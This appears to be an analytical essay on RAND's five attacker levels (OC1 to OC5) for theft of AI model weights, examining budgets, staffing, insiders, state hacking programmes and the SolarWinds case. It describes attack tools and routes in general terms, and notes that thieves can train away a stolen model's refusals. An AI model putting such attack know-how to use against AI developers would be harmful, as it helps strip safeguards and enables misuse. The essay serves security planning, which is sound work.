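# RAND's Five Attacker Levels, OC1 to OC5: Named Actors, Resource Figures and the Effect of AI Assistance

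## The RAND report and its five attacker levels

The operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, are a scale for grading attempts to steal an advanced AI model. They range from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 (OC1) to a thousand specialists who work for years for one of the world's strongest states, on a budget of up to $1 billion (OC5). The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation based in California, published in May of that year. Sella Nevo was the lead author, with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which describe the defences a system needs to withstand an attack at the corresponding OC level.

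### What a thief would get

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output, so anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND uses the word for all the learned parameters, including the ones that engineers call biases. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), the newsletter that announced the report on 30 May, described the weights as "everything a model has learned". For a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, the weights take up terabytes of storage.

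Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the data and years of accumulated engineering. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text), or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but could perhaps infer it from the weights.

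RAND's concern about stolen models goes beyond money. Nevo explained why in a podcast interview that summer (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). A company that sells access to its model over the internet can watch what customers do with it and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model on private machines where nobody is watching, and can train the refusals away. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation comes out. Nevo thought it might, if the concern is which country has the best models. But his main fear was that someone would use a model to do something terrible, with biological weapons as his leading example, and for that purpose it makes no difference that a better model exists elsewhere. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, one of the experts RAND consulted, had made the underlying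 point before the report came out. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes him as saying that an attacker with the whole file has "the entire neural network".

RAND left out a company's other secrets, such as its source code, training data and model designs, partly because weights are easier to defend. An architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know, and any one of them can memorize it and leave with it. Weights are far too large to memorize, and few people need to read them in full, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets staff use the model without copying it. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five attacker levels to the theft of training methods and design know-how. According to that report, stolen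 weights give an adversary a working capability at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the adversary builds afterwards, but only if the adversary has the computing power, data and engineers to build them.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, before its report came out in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's Llama in 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nevo played both down when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. Neither company was trying very hard to protect its weights. Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and meant to release it anyway. Mistral had shared its model fairly freely with clients, and when a client's employee posted it online, Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the poster credit the company. Leading developers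 have also lost things they wanted to keep, but these were not model weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* lists a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. RAND therefore had no public example of the theft of a closely guarded model to work from when it described who might attempt one and with what resources.

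### A common scale for companies and policymakers

By late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a policy that tied a model's safeguards to its capabilities. Such policies often specify which attackers a model should be safe from, but according to RAND, none had yet set out concrete plans for the security measures this would take. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI also required developers of certain powerful models to document how they protected the weights, VentureBeat reported. But a policymaker who reads that a company is secure against criminal groups, for example, learns little unless the policymaker and the company agree on what counts as a criminal group and roughly what it takes to stop one.

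RAND therefore aimed to create what its summary calls a "shared language". To that end, the report defines the five attacker levels, lists the ways someone might steal weights, and estimates how feasible each one is for each level of attacker. It also defines the five levels of security, each with a benchmark list of protective measures.

RAND deliberately chose fixed levels, although general security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from them and leave each organisation to work out its own requirements. RAND accepts that this suits a firm whose mistakes mostly hurt the firm itself. But it objects that companies left to themselves can reach very different ideas of good security, and that the public has a stake in the answer when a stolen model could do harm on a national scale. RAND also acknowledges that a prescribed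 list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular circumstances. It presents the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a full standard or a compliance regime, and takes no position on which models need which level of protection, or whether a given model needs any.

### How the authors made the levels

The work took more than a year, with an interim report in 2023. Its main source was interviews with experts. The methodology chapter of RAND's report counts 32 of them: six government national-security staff who specialise in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six other senior staff at such companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at one, and two specialists in insider threats. The conclusion gives the total as 31. The team also held workshops and drew on several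 hundred written sources, from academic papers to commercial security reports. The report says more than once that not every expert supports every conclusion.

The team defined the five attacker levels first, and the other parts of the report depend on them. Experts rated how feasible each method of attack was for each level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and those ratings helped to place the defences. A protective measure generally goes into the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks, though the team adjusted the lists by hand over several rounds of comment. Different boundaries between attackers would therefore change much of the defensive advice.

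Much depends on how the categories are defined, but RAND's methodology chapter spends only two sentences on it. RAND writes that it developed the categories "in consultation with experts" to classify operations roughly by resources and capabilities, and that they are thresholds along a continuum. The chapter does not derive the particular figures. Every staff number and budget in the definitions is a power of ten, so the figures are probably best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

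The evidence is also weaker for the higher levels. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that his team could be very confident about OC1 and OC2, because defenders see tens of thousands of such attacks every year. There are fewer cases at OC3, but enough for a decent understanding. For OC4 and OC5, he described "huge uncertainty". Some experts told the team that ordinary good practice already stops the best state operations, while others said that nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thought that the record ruled out the first view and that the second was a little overstated, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

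### Attack vectors, zero-days and insiders

Three terms from information security come up constantly in any discussion of the levels.

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. Some are ordinary, like guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others need people on the ground to bribe an employee, break in with weapons or, at the extreme, take over the site by military force. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of any computer someone plugs it into. RAND included a vector if its team found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

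A vector is usually one step in a longer operation. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to the best available reconstruction, the attackers first broke into companies that resell Microsoft products and used them to reach the networks of Microsoft's customers. They then exploited a flaw in a Microsoft login protocol to collect usernames and passwords, which probably got them into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. They tampered with the system that assembles the company's software, so that its updates carried a backdoor to 18,000 organisations. The attackers picked more than 200 of these for closer attention and went undetected for about 14 months. Each step corresponds to a different kind of vector,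 and blocking one might have stopped the rest.

A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or mitigated, so called because the vendor has had zero days to deal with it. Zero-days are valuable because honest researchers who discover a flaw tell the vendor first and publish only after the repair, so an attacker has to find it before they do. A talented individual can sometimes manage this, and an organisation with dozens of people searching is much more likely to succeed. A government can obtain flaws without searching for them. Nevo pointed to Chinese rules that require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the state. RAND therefore lists the discovery of a single zero-day and direct access to zero-days at scale as separate vectors. A company that stacks several independent defences can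 survive an attacker with one or two zero-days, because the flaw that opens the first layer will not open the next. Nevo said that stacking helps much less against an attacker with fifty or a hundred.

An insider threat is a person with authorised access to an organisation who acts against it, whether out of grievance or ideology or because an outsider has bribed or blackmailed them. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of the risk. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights in full, and each has a 98 per cent chance of never leaking them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, so a leak is more likely than not. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could name 50 people who deserve even that much trust. Insiders fit awkwardly on a scale that otherwise measures money and skill, and the definitions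 make special provision for them at OC3.

### The five definitions

The 2024 report defines the five levels on a single page, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full. Each definition has a title, a description of an imagined attacking team, and a sentence beginning "This includes" that lists the kinds of attacker at that level. The table quotes the titles and paraphrases the rest. The resource figures are staff, time and budget, and each budget covers a single operation.

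| Level and title | Staff and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Example actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure beforehand; no access to the target | Many hobbyists; more experienced hackers whose attacks are wholly untargeted |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The attacker's own infrastructure; no access to the target | Many lone professionals; capable groups when the target is random or a low priority |
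| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals; or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; for insiders, significant access to sensitive resources | Many famous criminal hacking groups; well-funded terrorist organisations; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
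| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in several fields, such as hacking, the recruitment of human sources and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people across the same fields, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; state resources | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states |

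"Preexisting infrastructure" means the tools, servers and footholds that an attacker already has when an operation begins. "State resources" are those that only a government can supply. The definitions mention the interception of communications and legal cover, which lets attackers break the law without fear of prosecution at home. When Nevo described the levels aloud to Rodriguez and Harris, he gave looser staff figures of dozens of people at OC3, hundreds at OC4 and thousands at OC5. The written figures are lower, and they are the ones to use.

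Each of the five definitions covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a specific team. That team, the reference operation, therefore marks the top of its level. The reference operation for OC3 has ten professionals and a million dollars, but three competent criminals with $50,000 and two months also belong there, because they are clearly more capable than the lone hacker of OC2 and well short of the ten professionals. Taken literally, the wording of OC5 includes even a hobbyist, who is less capable than a thousand state specialists. The natural label for an attack is therefore the lowest level whose reference operation it does not clearly exceed. The words "roughly" and "comparable" leave room for argument about attacks near a boundary.

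The levels grade operations, so the same attacker can appear at several levels. A criminal group that spends months on one carefully chosen company is running an OC3 operation. If it sends the same malicious email to a huge number of people, it is running an OC2 operation. Experienced hackers who attack entirely at random can rank as low as OC1. Countries also operate at different levels. According to the OC4 definition, the most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas they save OC5 for a handful of targets. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units, and said that most countries can't go beyond OC4. For a government that can, whether it counts as an OC4 or an OC5 threat to an AI company depends on how much it wants the company's model weights.

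Real attackers differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and initial access, and having more of one does not always mean having more of the others. STIX, an existing standard for exchanging threat information, describes some of these attributes qualitatively, while RAND combines them all into a single scale. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and advises readers concerned about an unusual attacker to choose the closest category, then adjust their defences for the differences. The levels' titles are only intuitive examples, and the definitions take precedence over them. A single scale lets RAND rank the levels so that each includes, by definition, all the capacities of those below it. A company that asks for protection against OC4 therefore does not have to list lesser attackers separately.

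The five levels divide a continuum. An attacker does not change in kind when its budget goes from $9,000 to $11,000, and the RAND report does not claim that attackers fall into five natural groups. OC2 and OC3 are still far apart. Many real operations fall between one person with $10,000 and ten people with $1 million, and all of them count as OC3. A defence built for OC3 has to cope with the strongest attackers in that band, even if few of them ever appear.

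Each security level is the defence against the attacker level with the same number, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename these levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, to distinguish them from a parallel set for algorithmic insights. Security levels are cumulative, like the attacker levels, so a system at SL4 has every control from SL1 to SL3. The requirements also increase with each level. For example, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

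A system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" thwart the matching attacks, or most of them. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly" be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024 the authors did not think anyone could build such a system yet, and they expected it would probably require help from the national security community.

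## Budget, staff and time: what the figures measure

Someone who knew a real operation's budget, staff and length could in principle find its level by comparing them with the figures in the five definitions. The result would depend on what those figures count, which RAND does not fully specify.

### How far apart the levels are

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Staff stays at one person for the first two levels and then rises tenfold at each step. The times are harder to compare because RAND states most of them loosely.

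A person-month is one person working full time for a month, so it combines staff and time in one number. The table below assumes that "several" means 4 working days at OC1, 3 weeks at OC2 and 4 months at OC3, that "years" means 3 years, and that everyone works full time throughout.

| Level | Staff × assumed time | Effort in person-months | Budget ceiling | Budget per person | Budget per person-month |
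|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 × 4 days | 0.2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| OC2 | 1 × 3 weeks | 0.7 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| OC3 | 10 × 4 months | 40 | $1 million | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| OC4 | 100 × 1 year | 1,200 | $10 million | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| OC5 | 1,000 × 3 years | 36,000 | $1 billion | $1 million | $28,000 |

From OC1 to OC5, the budget grows a millionfold and the effort almost 200,000-fold. Budget per person-month stays between $5,000 and $28,000 over the whole scale, so for most purposes budget and effort are two rough measures of the same thing.

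The steps are uneven, though. An OC2 attacker is still one person, who does about four times as much work as the OC1 amateur. Effort then rises nearly sixtyfold from OC2 to OC3, and thirtyfold at each of the next two steps. An analyst who misjudges an operation's effort by a factor of three could easily confuse OC1 with OC2, but would be less likely to get the level wrong higher up.

### The dip at OC4

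Budget per person-month, shown in the last column, falls by two-thirds between OC3 and OC4, then more than triples at OC5. It seems strange that a team from a leading state institution should have less money per person-month than a criminal gang.

The dip in budget per person-month at OC4 doesn't depend on the assumed times. OC3 and OC4 both have $100,000 per person, but the OC3 team spends it in several months and the OC4 team over a year, so OC4's rate is lower if "several months" means fewer than twelve. Even at nine months, OC3 would have $11,000 per person-month. OC5 has $1 million per person, so its rate would fall to OC4's only if "years" meant ten. At two years the OC5 rate is $42,000, and at five it is $17,000. OC4's rate is also below OC2's unless "several weeks" means more than five.

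Part-time work could explain the dip. RAND does not say that the 100 people at OC4 work only on this operation, and a large agency may well assign the same specialists to several at once. If they spent about a third of their time on this one while the OC3 hackers worked full time on theirs, the two rates would match.

Rounding could also produce the dip at OC4. To match the budget per person-month of the levels on either side, OC4 would need a little over $30 million. But budgets are given only in powers of ten, so the nearest choices were $10 million, which gives $8,000 per person-month, and $100 million, which gives $83,000. Both are off by a factor of about three, so a dip or a spike at OC4 was hard to avoid and may not mean anything.

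### What the budget has to pay for

In its chapter on attack vectors, RAND warns against judging an attack's feasibility by its full cost from start to finish. Its example is a flaw allowing remote control of the Chrome browser, which is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. For a state with a lot of infrastructure, the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the full cost, because the state has already built the capability and can reuse it. In an appendix, RAND applies the same reasoning to flaws in widely used software, which an attacker may be able to exploit very cheaply once the fixed costs of finding them "have already been paid". However, each use risks exposing a flaw that the attacker could have saved for other operations.

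RAND gives this as a reason current assessments may underestimate the threat, but does not connect it to the budgets in the definitions. Still, if the OC4 budget covers only marginal costs, a low figure per person-month makes sense.

The prices of hacking tools support this reading. At $500,000 per zero-day, an attacker could spend the whole $10 million OC4 budget on 20 of them and have nothing left for wages, yet RAND's advice on defending against OC4 assumes an attacker with access to large numbers of zero-days. *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post story on intelligence budgets leaked by Edward Snowden, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) set aside $25.1 million in fiscal 2013 to buy software flaws from private vendors. That is two and a half times the OC4 budget for one kind of supply. The NSA also designed most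 of its own implants, the malicious programs it leaves on other people's machines. Development budgets are larger still. Pomerleau (2019), a reporter on military technology, lists $198 million for cyber operations technology in the US Air Force's research request for the following year. An agency that charged these purchase and development costs to individual operations would struggle to run a large one for $10 million.

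Staff costs also suggest that the OC4 budget of $10 million could hardly cover the full cost of an American team of 100 for a year. The Daily Herald describes an NSA programme called GENIE, which breaks into foreign networks and keeps control of them, with a staff of 1,870 and a budget of $651.7 million. That is about $29,000 per person-month, three and a half times the OC4 figure and very close to the OC5 one. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $35 million for a year. The comparison is rough, because the staff number appears with data for 2011, the budget is for 2013, and the money also paid for equipment. Many countries also pay their hackers much less than the United States does.

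The explanation works less well for OC5. Those attackers have decades of infrastructure behind them, so their marginal costs should be especially low compared with their full costs, yet their budget per person-month is the highest of the five levels. An OC5 operation may need new tools for a single target, which earlier spending would not have covered. RAND does describe dedicated teams at this level that tailor their research to each targeted organisation. A need for new tools would reconcile the explanation with the OC5 figure, but it is a second assumption, and RAND doesn't make it about the budgets either.

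The definitions don't make clear whether the budget includes wages. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, each team has a "total budget" of up to a certain sum "on the specific operation". The word "total" suggests that wages count, but "on the specific operation" could exclude the salaries of officers whom the agency would employ anyway. That phrase also suggests that earlier investment doesn't count.

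Whether a budget figure includes salaries and overheads can change an operation's level. Suppose an intelligence service assigns 100 salaried officers to one AI company for a year and spends an extra $3 million on travel, servers and bribes. If only the extra spending counts, the operation is well within OC4's budget. If salaries and overheads count too, at GENIE's rate, it costs $38 million, almost four times the ceiling. The staff and time figures are the same either way, so they are safer to use for state operations. The choice makes less difference for criminals who pay for everything themselves. The same question arises for any attacker who rents AI instead of hiring staff.

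### A hundred operations a year

According to the OC4 definition, the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. At full size, 100 operations would cost $1 billion a year, a figure that can be compared with real budgets. Since each one lasts a year, they would also occupy 10,000 people at any given time. Smaller operations can count as OC4 too, so a country could run 100 of them for less.

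RAND gives several figures for the scale of state hacking but doesn't compare them with the definitions. One is that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. This is weak support for "more than 100", because most of the 231 were a different kind of operation. According to the Daily Herald, US agencies use "offensive" for operations that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data and computers. They count secret copying, which would include stealing model weights, separately as "exploitation".

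Exploitation happened on a far larger scale. GENIE had active implants on 68,975 machines in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448, because controlling an implant required human operators. A count of operations therefore depends heavily on what an agency calls an operation.

The same documents allow at least a rough estimate of the operations' average size. If GENIE's entire budget and staff had gone into the 231 operations, each would have had about $2.8 million and 97 person-months of work. Both figures are above those for the OC3 reference operation and well below those for the OC4 one, which would put the average in the lower part of OC4. But most of GENIE's work was exploitation, and other agencies contributed to the 231, including a CIA unit with hundreds of staff, so the average could easily be several times too high or too low. The documents also fall well short of showing that 10,000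 people were working on full-sized OC4 operations in 2011.

RAND also reports that the US Department of Defense "allocated" $3.7 billion or more to cyber operations in 2020, with a further $2.6 billion for training. However, the Pomerleau article that RAND cites is about a budget request, and according to a page from Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, the $3.7 billion was for offensive and defensive operations together. The full sum would pay for 100 full-sized OC4 operations three times over, but neither source gives the offensive share. An earlier article by Pomerleau (2019) puts the total budget of US Cyber Command, the military's own hacking force, at roughly $610 million in fiscal 2019, with 133 teams. That would cover 61 full-sized OC4 operations if the command did nothing else. The NSA's espionage would be additional.

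North Korea appears to match the OC4 figures surprisingly well. RAND reports that the country allegedly spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. This would pay for 40 to 80 full-sized OC4 operations a year. International Business Times' *North Korea Has Nearly 6,000 Trained Military Hackers That ‘Could Kill’ People* traces the percentage to Kim Heung-Kwang, a computer science professor who left the country in 2004 and also put the staff at about 6,000. That many people could fill 60 teams of 100, and the budget would come to $6,000 to $11,000 per person-month, a range that includes the OC4 figure.

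This deserves little weight, because both numbers come from one defector. He had been out of North Korea for more than a decade when he gave them to the BBC in 2015, although he said he was in constant touch with well-placed people there. Security Affairs' *High-profile defector warns of North Korea cyber capabilities* also quotes a military source who counted some 1,200 professional hackers in one North Korean unit. If they were the only people able to do the work, North Korea could staff 12 teams of 100.

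RAND cites congressional testimony from 2023 in which Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If that figure is right, China would have enough people for 100 OC4 operations, which would need 10,000 people, or about 6 per cent of the total. Wray was asking Congress for money at the time, and RAND does not break down what those hackers do.

A country at the top of the scale also has to pay for its OC5 operations. If "a handful" means five, and each costs $1 billion over three years, they add about $1.7 billion a year and 5,000 people, bringing the combined total for OC4 and OC5 to $2.7 billion a year and 15,000 people. The cost is still within the US request for offence and defence.

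None of these sources measures exactly the right thing, so they can only reveal large errors. They do suggest that $100 million, the other power of ten between the OC3 and OC5 budgets, would be too high for OC4. A hundred operations a year at that price would cost $10 billion, more than the $9.6 billion the Pentagon requested for all its cyber activities in 2020, including securing its own networks. But the data cannot show whether $3 million, $10 million or $30 million is the best ceiling for OC4.

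### Microsoft's estimate for SolarWinds

National budgets don't show how much goes into a single operation. The best-known public estimate for a single operation is of the number of engineers behind the SolarWinds hack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in CBS News' *SolarWinds* that when the company asked itself how many engineers had probably worked on the attacks, its answer was "certainly more than 1,000". Route Fifty's *At least 1,000 engineers worked on supply chain hack, tech exec says* (2021) reports that he gave senators a similar figure and said it came from an analysis of the engineering the attack required.

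SolarWinds' level depends almost entirely on Smith's figure of a thousand people, which is exactly the staff of the OC5 reference operation. If they had all worked for the roughly 14 months that the attackers went undetected, the total would be 14,000 person-months. That is about twelve times the OC4 figure and less than half the OC5 figure, and SolarWinds would count as OC5. With 100 people, the total would be 1,400 person-months, which is roughly OC4.

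That number is weak evidence. Smith did not explain in either account how it was calculated, and he gave no cost or breakdown by time or task. Microsoft could study the traces the attackers left in its own and its customers' systems, but it could not observe the team behind them. Microsoft was also a victim, having lost some of its source code to the intruders. When the interviewer asked how Microsoft had missed the attack, Smith pointed to the attacker's sophistication, and a high estimate of the team's size supported that explanation.

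Jon Miller, whose company sells cyber weapons to US intelligence agencies, was less impressed by the engineering. He told CBS News that he builds "much more sophisticated" things, and that he was impressed by the scope of the SolarWinds attack. His opinion isn't neutral either, because he has products to sell. The attackers rewrote 4,032 lines of code in the SolarWinds product, which is not much for a thousand engineers, though writing that code was only one part of the job.

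RAND's figures are also hard to apply to a hack with many victims, because they are for a specific operation and the report has no rule for dividing up work that serves a hundred targets at once. By Route Fifty's count, the hack affected nine federal agencies and 100 private companies. A thousand people spread over those victims come to about nine each, which is an OC3-sized team. An AI company that was one victim of such a campaign could reasonably say that it had faced either nine people or a thousand.

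### No published derivation

RAND's methodology chapter does not explain how the thresholds were derived, and the rest of the report doesn't appear to either. The appendix on interviews lists the team's initial questions to experts, which cover attack methods, security measures and priorities, but not what an operation costs or how many people it needs. The team later sent experts the five categories to review, so the experts could have objected to a figure, but the report does not record what they changed or why. The data on state hacking appear in the chapter on attack vectors, where RAND doesn't use them to support the definitions.

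Before their May 2025 workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked participants to evaluate adversaries' operational capacities, which gave the team a chance to revisit the figures. Their 2026 report reprinted all five definitions with the same numbers as the 2024 report. Perhaps nobody found a reason to change them. The team also wanted the two reports to share one attacker scale, which was a good reason to keep the numbers whatever the participants thought.

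## Infrastructure, access and the insider exception

Two attackers with the same staff, time and budget can still be very unequal if one starts with a stock of hacking tools, a way into the target or a government's help. The definitions describe these advantages in words instead of numbers. Attackers can buy some of them cheaply, but others take longer to build than the operation lasts or are available only from a government.

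### What infrastructure an attacker can buy

Attackers have more infrastructure at each level: none at OC1, "personal" at OC2, "major" at OC3, "vast" at OC4, and what a state has built up over decades at OC5. The definitions give no examples of "personal", "major" or "vast" infrastructure.

The tools needed to move from OC1 to OC2 are easy to buy. RAND's appendix on attack vectors mentions a $400-a-month phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication, the extra login check many companies require on top of a password. An amateur could pay for two months of it with the $1,000 OC1 budget. A USB drive that types an attacker's commands into a computer costs $80. Ready-made toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise test a system for a wide range of known flaws. The amateur mostly lacks the OC2 professional's skill and time.

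RAND reports that individual zero-days sell for between $10,000, which is the whole OC2 budget, and $2.5 million, which is two and a half times the OC3 budget. An OC3 team could afford a few at $200,000 each. It also already has major infrastructure, and if the budgets cover only marginal costs, as the OC4 figure suggests, whatever the team already owns does not count against its budget.

A state's stock of zero-days is much harder to match. Fifty of them would cost from $500,000 to $125 million at these prices, so an OC3 team could afford that many only at the low end of the range, where it is less likely to find flaws that would get it into a well-defended company. An agency that has collected flaws for years also has a reserve that a new team can't build in several months. RAND cites a 2017 estimate that a zero-day typically stays secret for five years after an exploit developer finds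 it, and adds that attackers can generally keep flaws they discover themselves for longer than ones they buy.

An attacker without OC5 infrastructure can't buy it during an operation that lasts years, because by definition it takes decades to prepare. One of RAND's examples is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. They weakened its machines and had access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. A rich attacker could buy a similar company today, but would have to wait for the right customers to install its products.

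Private companies sometimes sell what look like state capabilities. RAND describes how NSO Group, a private spyware company, for years let its clients run malicious software on any iPhone without the owner noticing. How hard it is for a criminal group to obtain OC4 infrastructure therefore depends partly on what such companies sell and to whom.

### Access to the target

Outside attackers at OC1, OC2 and OC3 start with no access to the organisation. The OC4 definition doesn't mention access to the target. The OC5 definition refers to "access developed over decades" but doesn't specify access to what. If the target is an AI company only a few years old, the phrase may mean access to the telephone networks, equipment makers and other suppliers the company depends on, since an attacker could hardly have spent decades developing access to the company itself.

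Starting without access doesn't limit attackers much, because they can often buy it. Passwords from old data leaks are for sale, and a buyer can get in if employees have reused them at work. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a poorly protected building, at almost no risk to themselves. Attackers can also go through a supplier. Those who broke into the US retailer Target got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. An OC3 team could pay for any of these methods, but it starts without access and has to spend money or risk detection to get it.

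### State resources and secret expertise

State resources first appear in the definition of OC4 and are repeated in the same words for OC5, so they distinguish OC4 from OC3 but not from OC5. They include more than legal cover and intercepted communications. For example, a border officer can demand a traveller's phone, as US officials did with a NASA employee returning from Chile. According to RAND, only a few states, and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies, have enough influence to plant a weakness in widely used infrastructure. Even the NSA has had mixed success in doing this.

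A government can protect a criminal group from prosecution, which the group cannot buy on an open market. A ten-person gang with this protection has one of OC4's distinguishing resources but OC3's staff and budget. For state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, and it warns that companies whose own government is willing to act against them will find it much harder to protect their weights. The same agency is therefore more dangerous to a company in its own country than to one abroad, although its OC level doesn't change.

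Only the definition of OC5 includes expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Such a lead can last more than a decade. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it, but it didn't become public until the late 1980s. The definition presumably means a lead across a whole field, because a single zero-day is also ahead of public knowledge and anyone with enough money can buy one.

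RAND doesn't limit this advantage strictly to OC5. It justifies the four independent layers of security at SL4, the defence against OC4, partly by the attackers' access to capabilities that "may be years ahead of public knowledge". Perhaps an OC4 team uses advanced tools that colleagues elsewhere in the agency built, while an OC5 team includes the people who build them. That would reconcile the two passages, but the distinction isn't in RAND's definitions.

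### Why insiders are in OC3

The OC3 definition covers insiders as well as the ten-person criminal team. These insiders have much less money and skill than the team, but they have "significant access to sensitive organization resources". The definition's example is a senior member of the company's research team.

Insiders are grouped with criminal teams at OC3 because robust defence against either takes about the same investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap, according to a footnote to the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. The rest of the scale places attackers by the resources they have.

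If a cheap product reliably stopped employees from copying weights, defending against insiders might cost no more than SL2 does. By the footnote's reasoning, insiders would then move down to OC2, even if their skills, money and permissions stayed the same. Cheaper firewalls would not change the ten hackers' level, because the definition sets it by staff, time, budget and infrastructure. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since the security levels are supposed to follow from the attacker levels, but for insiders the cost of defence helps set the attacker level.

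Still, the choice makes practical sense. If RAND graded insiders on money and skill alone, many would be at OC1, and even SL1 would need strict controls on a company's own researchers. But SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats SL2 has to stop, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Some defences against insiders also help against outsiders. SL3 requires a company to cut the number of people who can read the weights and to make everyone else work through software that resists copying. Both measures also help against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. Other measures help mainly against one group, such as programmes for spotting disloyal staff, which do little against an outsider exploiting a software flaw, or fast software updates, which do little against a researcher who already has authorised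 access.

The SL3 benchmark therefore includes everything needed to defend against both groups, so it costs more than defending against only one. If the two defences cost the same and shared half their measures by cost, SL3 would cost one and a half times as much as either. A company that worried only about outside criminals would pay for protection it didn't want. RAND gives no cost figures with the comparison, so readers can't check how close the two costs are.

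SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity to SL3's measures against insiders, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone with access. States can recruit employees too, so OC3 is best read as the level for insiders who act with few resources of their own.

### A disgruntled researcher with no budget

A senior researcher who resents the company might decide one evening to copy the weights, with no money for the attempt, no accomplices and no hacking experience. The operation's staff, time and budget fit OC1, but the insider clause puts it at OC3.

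OC3 is the better label for choosing defences. SL1 is meant for attackers who start outside, so a company cannot safely assume that it stops someone, such as a researcher, who already has permission to use the weights. But OC3 is misleading as a description of the attacker, because a reader who learns that a company suffered an OC3 attack will probably imagine a team of professional hackers. The researcher may be unable to do things that a lone OC2 hacker does routinely, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network. RAND's rule that each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it is therefore true of OC3 as a group, but not of every attacker in it.

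The clause also leaves open how much access is "significant". A receptionist with a building pass has more than any outside attacker at OC1 or OC2, but much less than the senior researcher. Job titles aren't a reliable guide to access. Experts told RAND that some people in technical operations or legal departments have "break glass" access for emergencies, which can include all the relevant encryption keys. A company lawyer with those keys could be more dangerous than a researcher who can only use the model through a restricted interface. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents with internal permissions.

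Former employees are another awkward case, because the clause covers insiders "within the organization". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them as a separate attack vector for stealing training methods and design know-how, and their experts thought this vector feasible even for OC1 attackers. That is plausible for ideas but less so for weights, which a former employee could steal only if they had kept a copy or could regain access.

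### A criminal group that recruits the researcher

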